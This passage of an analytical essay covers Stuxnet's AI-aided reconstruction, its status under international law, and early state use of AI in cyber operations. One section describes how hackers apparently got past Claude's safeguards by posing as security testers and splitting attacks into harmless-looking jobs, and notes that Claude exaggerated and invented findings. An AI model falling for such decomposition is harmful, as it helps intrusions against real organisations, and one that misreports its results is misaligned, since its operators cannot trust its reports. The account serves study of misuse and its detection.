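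In September 2026 an unidentified researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code. Tom's Hardware reported the release on 9 September in *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github*. A week later Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, attributed the reconstruction to AI and decompiled copies that were already public. Decompiling turns a finished program back into something like source code, but the result is usually hard to read because the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose are gone. AI models are good at working out what each piece does and writing it up clearly.

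The researcher did not leak the original source code, which is still secret. A reconstruction can behave like the original but be organised quite differently, so it is poor evidence of how the makers worked or who they were.

It lets a student or a defender read in an afternoon what took specialists months to work out in 2010, and it makes parts of Stuxnet easier for a programmer to reuse. But capable states have had the finished worm for 16 years and employ people who can read it without help.

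The reconstruction is badly out of date as a weapon. According to Tom's Hardware, it needs Windows XP or Windows 7, and seeing the payload's full effect requires the right Siemens software and ideally the hardware. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws long ago. The methods used on the controllers have become outdated more slowly because they relied on features of the product, and Langner complained in 2013 that several still had no fix. But the payload acts only if it finds the particular arrangement of machines at Natanz around 2009. To attack another plant, someone would have to replace the payload, which was the hardest part for Stuxnet's makers to get right.

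The reconstruction method probably matters more than this one program. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor belonging to Turla, a Russian-speaking espionage group. If that becomes routine, a state that uses a new cyber weapon should expect anyone who captures a copy to have readable code soon afterwards. Stuxnet's makers had years before outsiders fully understood their code.

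AI may also reduce the work of adapting an attack to other equipment. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout had Anthropic's Claude adapt an exploit from one model of WAGO industrial controller to another. The work took hours and ended with the controller permanently disabled. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to damage machines unnoticed, as at Natanz, because engineers would soon notice a dead controller, but it might be enough for someone who only wanted to stop the plant.

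## What Stuxnet did to law and to accepted state conduct

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Most international lawyers hold that an armed attack is graver than a mere use of force, following the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to answer with force. It can complain to the Security Council or take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law allows in response to another state's breach.

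### How the Tallinn experts judged it

The Charter's drafters did not define either threshold, and they were thinking of armies. In 2009 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, invited twenty lawyers and scholars to work out how the existing rules apply to computers. Their report, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), is not NATO policy and is not legally binding. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who directed the project, explains in *Law of Cyber Warfare* that the group kept to existing law and did not speculate about how it would develop, because states had so far done little in this field that could guide them.

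The experts decided to judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so it counts as force if a bombing with the same results would. They thought damaging or destroying objects was unambiguously force, and Stuxnet had broken centrifuges. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the group was unanimous on this point.

The experts split over whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack. Some thought it was, given the damage to the centrifuges, unless anticipatory self-defence could justify it. The *Tallinn Manual* is not quite consistent on this point. In one place the experts agree that any use of force that damages or destroys property is grave enough to be an armed attack, which would include Stuxnet. In another they say the harm must be "significant" and concede that nobody knows exactly where the lower limit lies. The loss of about 1,000 centrifuges at a plant that went on enriching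 uranium is close to any such limit. A second group of experts left these rules essentially unchanged in 2017 and was still divided about Stuxnet.

The United States has long rejected the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. After the Nicaragua judgment, it took the position that any illegal use of force can give the victim a right of self-defence. If Stuxnet was an illegal use of force, the American view would have entitled Iran to respond with necessary and proportionate force. Most lawyers take a narrower view, under which Iran's right to do so is doubtful.

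For less clear cases, the experts listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh when deciding whether to call something force. They presented these factors as predictions of how states would react, not as legal tests. The factors give a mixed result for Stuxnet.

| Factor | Governments are more likely to see force if | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | People or property suffer physical harm | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, no known injuries |
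| Immediacy | The effects come quickly | The code waited for weeks, and the damage built up over months |
| Directness | Little stands between the act and the harm | The code itself changed the rotors' speed |
| Invasiveness | The attacker enters a well-secured system | Controllers behind an air gap in a nuclear plant |
| Measurability | Others can count the damage | Outsiders have to infer it from inspectors' reports |
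| Military character | Armed forces are involved | Intelligence agencies reportedly ran the operation |
| State involvement | A state's role is clear and close | Neither government has acknowledged a role |
| Presumptive legality | The act is not of a kind the law leaves alone, such as spying | Physical sabotage |

Stuxnet scores low on immediacy, measurability and state involvement mainly because its makers wanted the damage to look like ordinary equipment failure. This concealment gave other governments less reason to call the attack a use of force, though it did not make it lawful.

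James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Washington Times that the experts were "writing way ahead of practice" and that a cyber attack would generally not be an act of force. Schmitt partly agreed, saying in the same article that states, not scholars, make law.

Lewis's objection is weaker now that many governments have published their views. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that every state that had addressed the question judged cyber operations by their consequences. They also found wide agreement that extensive damage to objects is a use of force, and no state that disagreed. Schmitt has an obvious interest in finding that states agree with his own project, but the national statements he quotes support him. A government could still argue that the damage from Stuxnet was not "extensive".

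### The arguments for calling it lawful

The usual justification for Stuxnet is anticipatory self-defence, the idea that a state may use force before it is attacked. The Tallinn experts accepted this principle. Most of them thought a state could act when it faced its last feasible chance to defend itself, which might come long before the attack, and rejected the stricter view that the enemy must be about to strike.

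This helps the defenders of Stuxnet, at least at first. Iran could have moved its centrifuges to a secret site, and an attack after it had built a bomb would have come too late. Israel could reasonably argue that its chance to act would end years before any missile launch.

But the experts' test also requires the attacker to be clearly committed to launching an armed attack. They said that a preventive strike on a country that lacks either the means or the intent to attack is unlawful, however hostile the country is. Iran had no nuclear weapon in 2007, and American intelligence agencies concluded that year that it had stopped working on one in 2003. Israel's agencies disagreed. Even if they were right, a decision to build a weapon would not show a commitment to use it, so the argument fails the experts' test. It would succeed only under a much broader doctrine of preventive war, which none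 of the experts is recorded as supporting.

Governments had judged a similar case in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel acknowledged the raid and said it had acted in self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone, but it still falls under the ban on force, because damage to property is enough. The lack of known deaths does make the attack easier to defend as proportionate, and it is a reason to doubt that this was an armed attack. Supporters often compare Stuxnet with the air strike that Israel might have carried out instead. That is a serious moral argument, but in law a milder use of force still needs its own justification.

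A lawyer might also try to defend Stuxnet as a countermeasure, since the IAEA's board had found in 2005 that Iran was in breach of its inspection agreement. Most of the Tallinn experts thought countermeasures could not include force, although a minority would have allowed some force.

Stuxnet would clearly have been lawful if the Security Council had authorised it. To explain the Council's powers, the experts imagined a state that was developing nuclear weapons, had ignored the Council's demands and had withstood economic sanctions. They wrote that the Council could authorise cyber operations to disrupt the programme. The example is close to Iran's situation after December 2006, when the Council first imposed sanctions on it. But the Council never authorised force against Iran, and Russia and China, which can both veto its resolutions, were unlikely to let it.

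A state that uses force in self-defence must also report this to the Security Council at once. Neither the United States nor Israel did. Failing to report does not forfeit the right of self-defence, but the judges in the Nicaragua case said it could suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. The public record contains no legal claim from either government, so every defence of Stuxnet comes from outsiders. On the existing arguments, Stuxnet was probably an illegal use of force.

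### What Iran and other governments said

Iran did not publicly invoke self-defence. In November 2010 its officials admitted to a problem with a limited number of centrifuges and said they had caught the virus in time. In April 2011 Gholamreza Jalali, head of Iran's civil defence organisation, blamed Siemens for helping the attackers and said that Iranian officials should pursue the company legally, which did not amount to accusing a state of an armed attack.

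Iran had several reasons not to claim self-defence. Its leaders would have had to admit serious damage at a plant they described as thriving, and to prove who had caused it. They would also have raised expectations of a military response against two much stronger countries.

A state has to act in self-defence reasonably soon, or its response becomes retaliation. The Tallinn experts used Stuxnet as their example of an attack whose cause and author might stay unknown for a long time. In such a case, they thought, the victim could use force only if it reasonably expected further attacks. Iran might have met that condition, because the attackers had returned with new versions in 2009 and 2010. Still, the rule favours an attacker who can stay hidden long enough.

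According to the NSA, Iran retaliated by flooding American banks' websites with traffic, using hackers who posed as an independent group. Iran could not have called this lawful self-defence without admitting responsibility. Neither side offered a legal case for its cyber attacks.

Ten years after the worm's discovery, Iran's armed forces published their view that a cyber operation is legally a use of force if it causes widespread and grave damage to people or property. Wrecked machines in one underground hall may not meet that description. Iran, the main victim of Stuxnet, thus chose a higher threshold than the Tallinn experts had, perhaps because it had since become an attacker too. A note in Efrony and Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) reports that Huang Zhixiong, a Chinese professor of international law, criticised the experts' threshold as too low.

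Russia was among the few governments to complain loudly. In January 2011 Dmitry Rogozin, its ambassador to NATO, said that the worm could have caused a new Chernobyl at Bushehr, the nuclear power station that Russia was helping Iran to finish. He called on NATO to investigate. His objection was to the danger, which he overstated, since the payload activated only at plants laid out like Natanz.

America's allies mostly said nothing about the attack. *Stuxnet (2010)*, an entry in the incident database of the CCDCOE in Tallinn, notes that no state made an official statement and lists the suspected actor as "Unknown". The same centre had sponsored the experts who judged the attack to be an illegal use of force unless it could be justified.

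American officials spoke about the law in general but not about Stuxnet. In September 2012, three months after newspapers described Obama's part in the operation, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, gave a speech on international law in cyberspace. He said that operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. His examples were a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area and plane crashes. A note in Efrony and Shany's article records that Admiral Michael Rogers, nominated in 2014 to lead the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators that the government's criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified.

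### How an unacknowledged act can set a norm

Much of international law is custom, which states make by behaving in a certain way in the belief that the law permits or requires it. Custom needs both the behaviour, which lawyers call practice, and the belief, which they call *opinio juris*. Lawyers look for evidence of the belief in public statements, official publications and legal advice.

A covert operation supplies at most the practice that custom requires. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies how such rules develop, concluded in 2018 that practice must be known to other states before it can contribute to custom. Stuxnet met that condition once researchers and reporters exposed it. But the exposure revealed only what the two governments had done, and they have never said that they thought it was lawful.

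The silence of other governments does not show that they considered Stuxnet lawful. The Commission accepts that a failure to object can be evidence that states regard a practice as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. In 2010, a government asked to condemn Stuxnet could fairly have said that it did not know who was responsible. That answer was less convincing after 2012, but still possible, because all the accounts relied on unnamed officials. Many of the silent governments were also American allies, with reasons for staying silent that had little to do with law.

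Two Israeli air raids show why it matters whether a state acknowledges an attack. When Israel defended its 1981 attack on Osirak, it gave other governments a legal claim to reject, and they rejected it. That strengthened the rule against preventive strikes. When Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, it said nothing for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and very few governments protested. The rule did not change, but governments learned that they could break it and go unpunished if they kept quiet.

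Efrony and Shany tested whether states accept the Tallinn rules in practice by studying eleven cyber operations, all later than Stuxnet. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules. Some states were also more interested than others in making the law more certain. Governments that carry out such operations have little to gain from a precise rule against them. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, was less pessimistic. In *Slow Process of Normativizing Cyberspace*, he replied that states do not treat cyberspace as a place without rules. He pointed to their many declarations that international law applies there, which he compared to an architect's plan for a house. Stuxnet did not add to these declarations, since no state has made a legal claim about it.

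Expectations can change without any change in the law. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, define norms as expectations of proper behaviour for actors with a given identity. They criticise diplomats for treating norms as products that are finished once everyone agrees on a text. In their account, a norm begins either when somebody campaigns for it or when habits change, and it spreads through incentives, persuasion and the wish to belong to a group.

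An unacknowledged attack can set a norm only through habit, because a state cannot campaign for conduct it will not admit to. Others see that the attack happened and had few consequences, and they adjust their idea of what is normal. Norms set this way are usually vague, because a silent state does not say where the limits are and others have to guess which parts of its conduct were meant as an example. Observers have drawn three quite different norms from Stuxnet.

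### Did it open the door to sabotage in peacetime?

Many people think Stuxnet made it acceptable to attack another country's infrastructure in peacetime. Michael Hayden took this view when he said others would conclude that someone had "legitimated" such attacks. If he was right, states that had held back should have begun them after 2010 because they thought the rules had changed.

Later events partly support him. Iranian hackers attacked American banks, hackers linked to Russia tampered with the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and Israel and Iran reportedly attacked each other's civilian services in 2020. None of these countries was formally at war with its victim. The 2020 exchange is the best example because Iran had been the target of Stuxnet and Israel was reportedly one of the two countries that made it.

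But these events show only that the attacks came after Stuxnet. The theory also requires that the attackers had earlier held back out of respect for a rule, and there is little sign of that. Whoever made fast16 had already built software for sabotage in 2005. Russia, which is blamed for most of the serious later attacks, had already seized Crimea and was in an armed conflict with Ukraine when its hackers first cut the power there, so it hardly needed an American precedent. The attackers also nearly always denied what they had done, which would be odd if they thought it had become acceptable.

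CCDCOE calls Stuxnet a precedent because it demonstrated that cyber weapons could destroy infrastructure. That changes what governments think is possible, which is different from changing what they think is permitted. Internal documents could settle whether Stuxnet also made governments think such attacks were permitted. If Russian planning papers showed that Russia was preparing its later attacks before 2010, or discussed them without mentioning Natanz, that theory would fail for the country where it matters most. It would be much stronger if the papers cited Natanz as a reason to expect no punishment.

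### Or was it old-fashioned sabotage with a new tool?

States sabotaged each other's weapons programmes long before they could do it with software. In April 1979 a bomb damaged reactor parts in a warehouse near Toulon, France, shortly before they were due to be shipped to Iraq's Osirak reactor. Reporters have attributed the bomb to Mossad, but Israel has never acknowledged it. Iraq's supplier built replacements, and nobody went to war over it. One view is that governments treated Stuxnet the same way because they saw it as the same sort of act.

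Iran played down the damage from Stuxnet, removed the worm from its computers and, if the NSA is right, retaliated under a false name. Other governments ignored the attack, and nobody invoked the UN Charter. Iran and its adversaries kept their conflict short of open war for fifteen years. The explosion that cut the power at Natanz in 2021 drew much the same reaction as the worm.

States tolerate covert sabotage partly because the victim usually cannot prove who did it, but this tolerance had limits even before cyber weapons. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour and killed a photographer. New Zealand caught two of the agents, and France then had to admit its part, apologise and pay compensation. The United States and Israel have paid no compensation for Stuxnet, even though few people doubt their role, which suggests that detailed press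 reports do a government much less harm than the capture of its agents.

Governments had long tolerated spying and the occasional explosion, but nothing in that practice covered sabotage that broke into thousands of uninvolved companies on the way to one target, as happened when Stuxnet spread around the world. Nor did it cover Nitro Zeus, for which American hackers had reportedly broken into Iran's civilian networks in advance. A physical equivalent would be leaving explosives permanently in another country's power stations, which governments had not tolerated.

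This account would be hard to defend if a victim had treated cyber sabotage as a new kind of act, for example by claiming self-defence against damage that it would have ignored if a bomb had caused it. It would also be weakened if governments began to acknowledge such attacks in peacetime. The American military's openness about its cyber operations against Iran in 2026 is not clear evidence of such a change, because those operations were part of a war that nobody could hide.

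### Or did its restraint set a standard?

Stuxnet was also unusually limited for a weapon. Its payload attacked one type of plant, it had expiry dates, and it is not known to have hurt anyone. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, said in 2012 that it looked as if a team of Washington lawyers had supervised the code. According to David Sanger's sources, Obama hoped such limits would start to establish rules for these weapons. Russia and others later broke any rules those limits may have established.

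Stuxnet does differ from some later attacks. The makers of Triton tampered with equipment that protects workers from explosions and toxic gas. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It had no check comparable to Stuxnet's for a particular plant, and it spread through companies around the world and cost them billions of dollars.

However, people can follow a standard only if they know about it. Neither government has said that the limits were a matter of principle, and the need for secrecy could also explain them. Langner thinks the attackers limited the damage to stay hidden, and a payload that ignored every other plant was also less likely to attract attention. Sanger's account suggests that the attackers had both motives, but an outsider cannot tell from the code whether principle, secrecy or both led to the limits.

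The Americans do not seem to have treated the limits as binding, since their Nitro Zeus plan included the Iranian power grid. The 2022 attack on Iranian steel plants, in which the attackers said they had taken care not to injure workers, is perhaps the closest any attack has come to imitating Stuxnet's restraint. But many analysts suspect Israel of that attack, so it may show only that one of Stuxnet's makers continued its own practice. Evidence that another state had limited an attack and cited Natanz as its model would support the idea that Stuxnet's restraint set a precedent, but none has appeared.

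The account that treats Stuxnet as an extension of older sabotage explains more than the other two. It explains why Iran said little, why other governments stayed silent, and why neither side made a legal argument. Hayden was probably right that Stuxnet made such attacks seem more normal, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of showing that they were possible. The attackers' restraint matters to any moral judgement of the operation, but other states do not seem to have taken a rule from it.

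### Did it weaken American objections?

Iran has invoked Stuxnet most directly in response to American complaints. When the United States charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks in March 2016, its attorney general said the government would not allow anyone "to sabotage American financial institutions". Iran's foreign ministry replied that a country that had endangered millions of people by attacking peaceful nuclear facilities was in no position to accuse others. In 2019 Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif told an American television interviewer that the United States had started the cyber war, and named Stuxnet.

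Chinese organisations use Stuxnet more as background. In April 2023 an association of Chinese cybersecurity companies published a history of American hacking that began with Stuxnet. Antiy's *Extracting Defense Principles from Overlooked Details* (2026) appeared two days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran that February. In the introduction, Antiy links Stuxnet to that war and to the American raid on Venezuela, and says it opposes armed intervention and unilateral sanctions.

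The rest of the document is less hostile than one might expect. Antiy calls Stuxnet a masterpiece of engineering and says that it held up Iran's nuclear programme for a long time, though the inspectors' figures do not support so large an effect. It blames Iran for having almost no defences apart from the air gap, and advises Chinese readers to keep better records of what happens on their networks. The introduction makes no legal argument, although a Chinese author who wanted to argue that Stuxnet was illegal could have quoted NATO's own experts. Antiy is a company, however, and does not speak for the Chinese government.

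Chinese diplomats have generally found better replies to American accusations than Stuxnet. When the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial spying in May 2014, China's foreign ministry cited American wiretapping, which Edward Snowden had exposed the year before. Wiretapping was a closer match for the accusation, since Stuxnet is a good reply only when the United States objects to sabotage.

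None of this shows that Stuxnet made the United States lose an argument it would otherwise have won. Iran, Russia and China would have rejected American accusations anyway, as governments accused of hacking nearly always do. Stuxnet would have done real harm if countries without a stake in the dispute had refused to join an American protest and given Natanz as the reason, but there is no well-known case of this. In 2015 Russian and Chinese experts joined American ones at the UN in agreeing that states should not illegally damage each other's critical infrastructure, and in 2018 several allies joined the United States in blaming Russia for NotPetya.

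Stuxnet may instead have hurt the United States by discouraging its officials from calling other states' cyberattacks illegal uses of force. They charged the Iranian bank hackers as criminals, and the White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate". After Stuxnet, the United States can more easily accuse others of recklessness than of illegal force, because it can claim that its own weapon was aimed at one plant. Officials may have chosen these words for other reasons, such as to avoid pressure for a military response. But if the United States called destroying machinery with software an illegal use of force, it would have to expect questions about Natanz, and it still has no public answer to them.

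## The first known state uses of AI in cyber operations

While governments avoided questions about Stuxnet, hackers working for some of them began to use AI, at first only for routine tasks. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) cites Microsoft's 2024 finding that a Russian military intelligence unit had used language models to research satellite communications and radar and to write scripts. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported a spying campaign in which AI had done most of the hacking.

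### The Claude espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them.

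The hackers chose the targets, and a system they had built split each operation into small jobs for copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The hackers stepped in at a few points to approve a break-in, the use of stolen passwords or the removal of data. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security firms testing defences and by making each job look harmless on its own. Most of their other tools were freely available.

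Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this on the number and speed of the requests, which at times came several to a second. It did not define a unit of work, however, so the figure is hard to interpret. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the ranges were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people account for 4 or 5 per cent of the time, well below the 10 to 20 per cent of total effort that Anthropic credits to them. The rest of their effort may have gone into choosing targets and setting up the system.

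The hackers probably also spent that time checking Claude's work. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the hackers had to verify everything Claude told them, which is hard to do properly in a few minutes.

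Anthropic discovered the campaign itself. Claude runs on servers that record users' requests, and the sustained activity triggered the company's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. It used Claude to analyse the evidence, much as researchers later used AI to decode fast16. Siemens and Microsoft could not monitor Stuxnet in this way and learned of it only from outsiders. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, and would have seen nothing if the hackers had run a different model on their own computers.

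Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's account. The company attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) noted, but did not publish its evidence for this or name any victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had also left out the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same hackers. Dan Tentler, who runs an American security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could.

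The criticism is stronger against some of Anthropic's claims than others. The company had records of the hackers' requests and Claude's actions, so it is unlikely to be wrong about the outline of the campaign. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is an estimate that makes Anthropic's product look powerful, though the report also showed that Claude's safeguards had failed. The link to the Chinese state is the hardest claim to assess, because readers must rely on the company's statement alone.

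China denied involvement. In Washington, Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation of AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that companies seeking favourable rules were manipulating him. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

### Iranian hackers and industrial controllers

The evidence about Iran concerns industrial controllers, the kind of equipment that Stuxnet attacked. On 11 and 12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops. The changes started fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food, with food losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). France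 therefore publicly named a state within a month of the attack, which Iran did not do in the months after researchers exposed Stuxnet.

It is much less clear whether the hackers used AI. The best evidence comes from Recorded Future, an American security company that tracks a group known as CyberAv3ngers or GreenJuliett. The company thinks the group is probably part of Shahid Kaveh. In October it examined servers that the group was likely using and found private chat applications for Persian speakers and a configuration for LiteLLM, a program that gives access to several AI models through one interface. It also saw servers in the group's network communicating with servers that host Claude. Two years earlier OpenAI had banned accounts linked to the same group, which had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and draft scripts. The group seems to have moved from personal chatbot accounts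 to its own system.

Recorded Future has not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude. Sabin (2026) reports in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that the company's researchers think the group or an affiliate was probably behind the attacks on European refrigeration, but have not independently linked the group's servers to the attacks or established whether AI played a part.

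Two other pieces of evidence make AI's involvement plausible. An Israeli specialist who responds to such attacks told NPR that AI appeared to help Iranian hackers quickly learn how refrigeration equipment works. The security company Claroty used AI to recreate six months of its own research on one of the makes of equipment involved, in 28 minutes and for about $6. But Claroty already knew what there was to find, and its experiment doesn't show that the Iranians used AI, only that they could have done so cheaply.

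The recent attacks also have explanations that do not involve AI. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a campaign against industrial systems left exposed to the internet, where attackers have no air gap to cross. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that Iranian hackers had "taken the gloves off", and he thinks the war explains more of the increase in attacks than AI does. The lull in Iran's attacks after the 2015 nuclear deal supports his view.

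American agencies had already warned in August that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens S7 industrial controllers in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Stuxnet attacked controllers from the same series. The agencies did not identify the hackers, so their warning is good evidence that somebody is using AI against industrial plants, but not that a state is.

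### Russia, the United States and Israel

A group called GreyVibe has used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and other AI tools against Ukrainian military, government and civilian targets since August 2025. Researchers think it uses AI to write malware, disguise it and compose deceptive messages partly because its members lack some of the skills to do so themselves. OffSeq's *Russia-Linked ‘GreyVibe’ Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* describes them as Russian speakers in the Moscow time zone. Their targets would suit the Russian government, but their language and working hours don't show who employs them. The military intelligence unit that Microsoft caught using AI in 2024 is a clearer example of Russian state use, although its use of AI was more limited.

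There is less evidence about American and Israeli forces, and it does not confirm that either country has used AI in cyber attacks. General Caine's description of Cyber Command's part in the February 2026 attack on Iran does not establish whether its operators used AI. Israel has not acknowledged most of the cyber attacks attributed to it, and has not described its tools.

The known cases probably overrepresent America's adversaries, and among them the hackers who relied on American AI, because of who reports such cases. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Recorded Future are all American companies, and the first three found hackers abusing their products. An American agency that used an American model under contract would not be abusing it, so it would not appear in a report on misuse. A state that ran its own model would be even harder for a company to catch.

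### Encryption weaknesses that AI companies found

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a separate notice, it called the discoveries "a significant threat".

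These statements are easier to reconcile if they concern different attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. An attack that only a rich state could carry out would be a serious concern for a defence ministry but not for most bank customers.

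Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had discovered the encryption flaws. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not name an algorithm and will not publish their methods. They have restricted access to the findings and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when."

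According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), unnamed sources told The New York Times that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. In this widely used method, a user chooses a secret number *k* and publishes the point *kP*, the sum of *k* copies of a fixed point *P* on a curve. A computer can calculate *kP* almost instantly. Working backwards from *kP* to *k* on a common 256-bit curve takes around 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published general methods for ordinary computers, far more than any existing machine can perform. A large enough quantum computer could do it, but nobody has built one.

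The discovery's importance depends on whether it needs a quantum computer, which Whitehouse would not say. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, described three possibilities in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. The first is a faster attack for ordinary computers, which he said would be "fairly serious" if it was efficient in practice. The others are a better quantum attack and a better way of correcting a quantum computer's errors, either of which would only reduce the size of the quantum computer that an attacker must first build. He saw no public evidence favouring any of the three.

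### Warning everyone or keeping the secret

A government that learns of such a weakness can warn everyone or keep it for intelligence. If it gives a full warning, users learn what to replace, but so do the foreign governments whose messages it wants to read. If it keeps quiet, it may be able to read those messages for years, while its own citizens and companies keep relying on encryption that a rival might also learn to break. For software flaws, American agencies weigh these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process favours secrecy. Michael Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that it needs to change because AI will uncover many new flaws.

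The choice is harder for a weakness in mathematics than for the Windows shortcut flaw that Stuxnet's makers kept secret. Microsoft could fix that flaw with an update, but a mathematical weakness forces everyone who uses the affected method to replace it, and some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Even prompt replacement cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the NSA's view that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

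Using such a weakness may also leave very little evidence. Stuxnet's makers had to put their code on other people's computers, where researchers eventually found it. A state that had already intercepted encrypted messages could decrypt them on its own machines, and the people who sent them would have nothing to examine.

The American government has so far announced that the weaknesses exist and told people to change their encryption, but it has not identified the affected algorithms. This gives users a reason to hurry without giving attackers the details. It also leaves the NSA free to exploit the weaknesses while users switch. There is no public evidence that it has done so or decided not to.

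At least four organisations know something about the discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI have the findings themselves. The companies made private disclosures to the NSA, but how much technical detail they included is not public. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA. Nobody can say whether another government or AI company has found the same thing.

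How long the secret might last depends partly on how OpenAI made its discovery. The two companies say they worked separately. The New York Times' sources said that Anthropic found the weakness in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. If OpenAI had no hint from Anthropic, two laboratories found the same weakness within weeks, and others with similar models could soon find it too. OpenAI's success is weaker evidence of this if it knew roughly what to look for, but in that case the public warning and the leak about elliptic curves may have given everyone else a similar hint.

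The NSA is also trying to control further research. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency is considering restricting such work. Soghoian, drawing on the same report, writes that the NSA has already made the companies stop and has proposed rules for what they may do in future. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the effort to a secret regulatory regime.

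A pause could protect the public by giving people time to change their encryption before anyone finds a better attack. It could also preserve an advantage for the NSA, which defends American secrets and reads foreign ones. Soghoian also asks whether the agency knew of the weakness before the companies reported it. He thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and will not work, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. He is probably right that a pause would not work for long, since the NSA cannot stop foreign laboratories from studying the same mathematics.

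## Stuxnet as a guide to the first use of a new AI capability

The encryption weaknesses give the American government a choice that Stuxnet's makers also had. A state with a capability its rivals have never seen used can use it now, and perhaps expose it, or save it for a more important occasion. Saving it is also risky, because someone else may find the same weakness or the target may change its equipment.

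### When to use a weapon that may work only once

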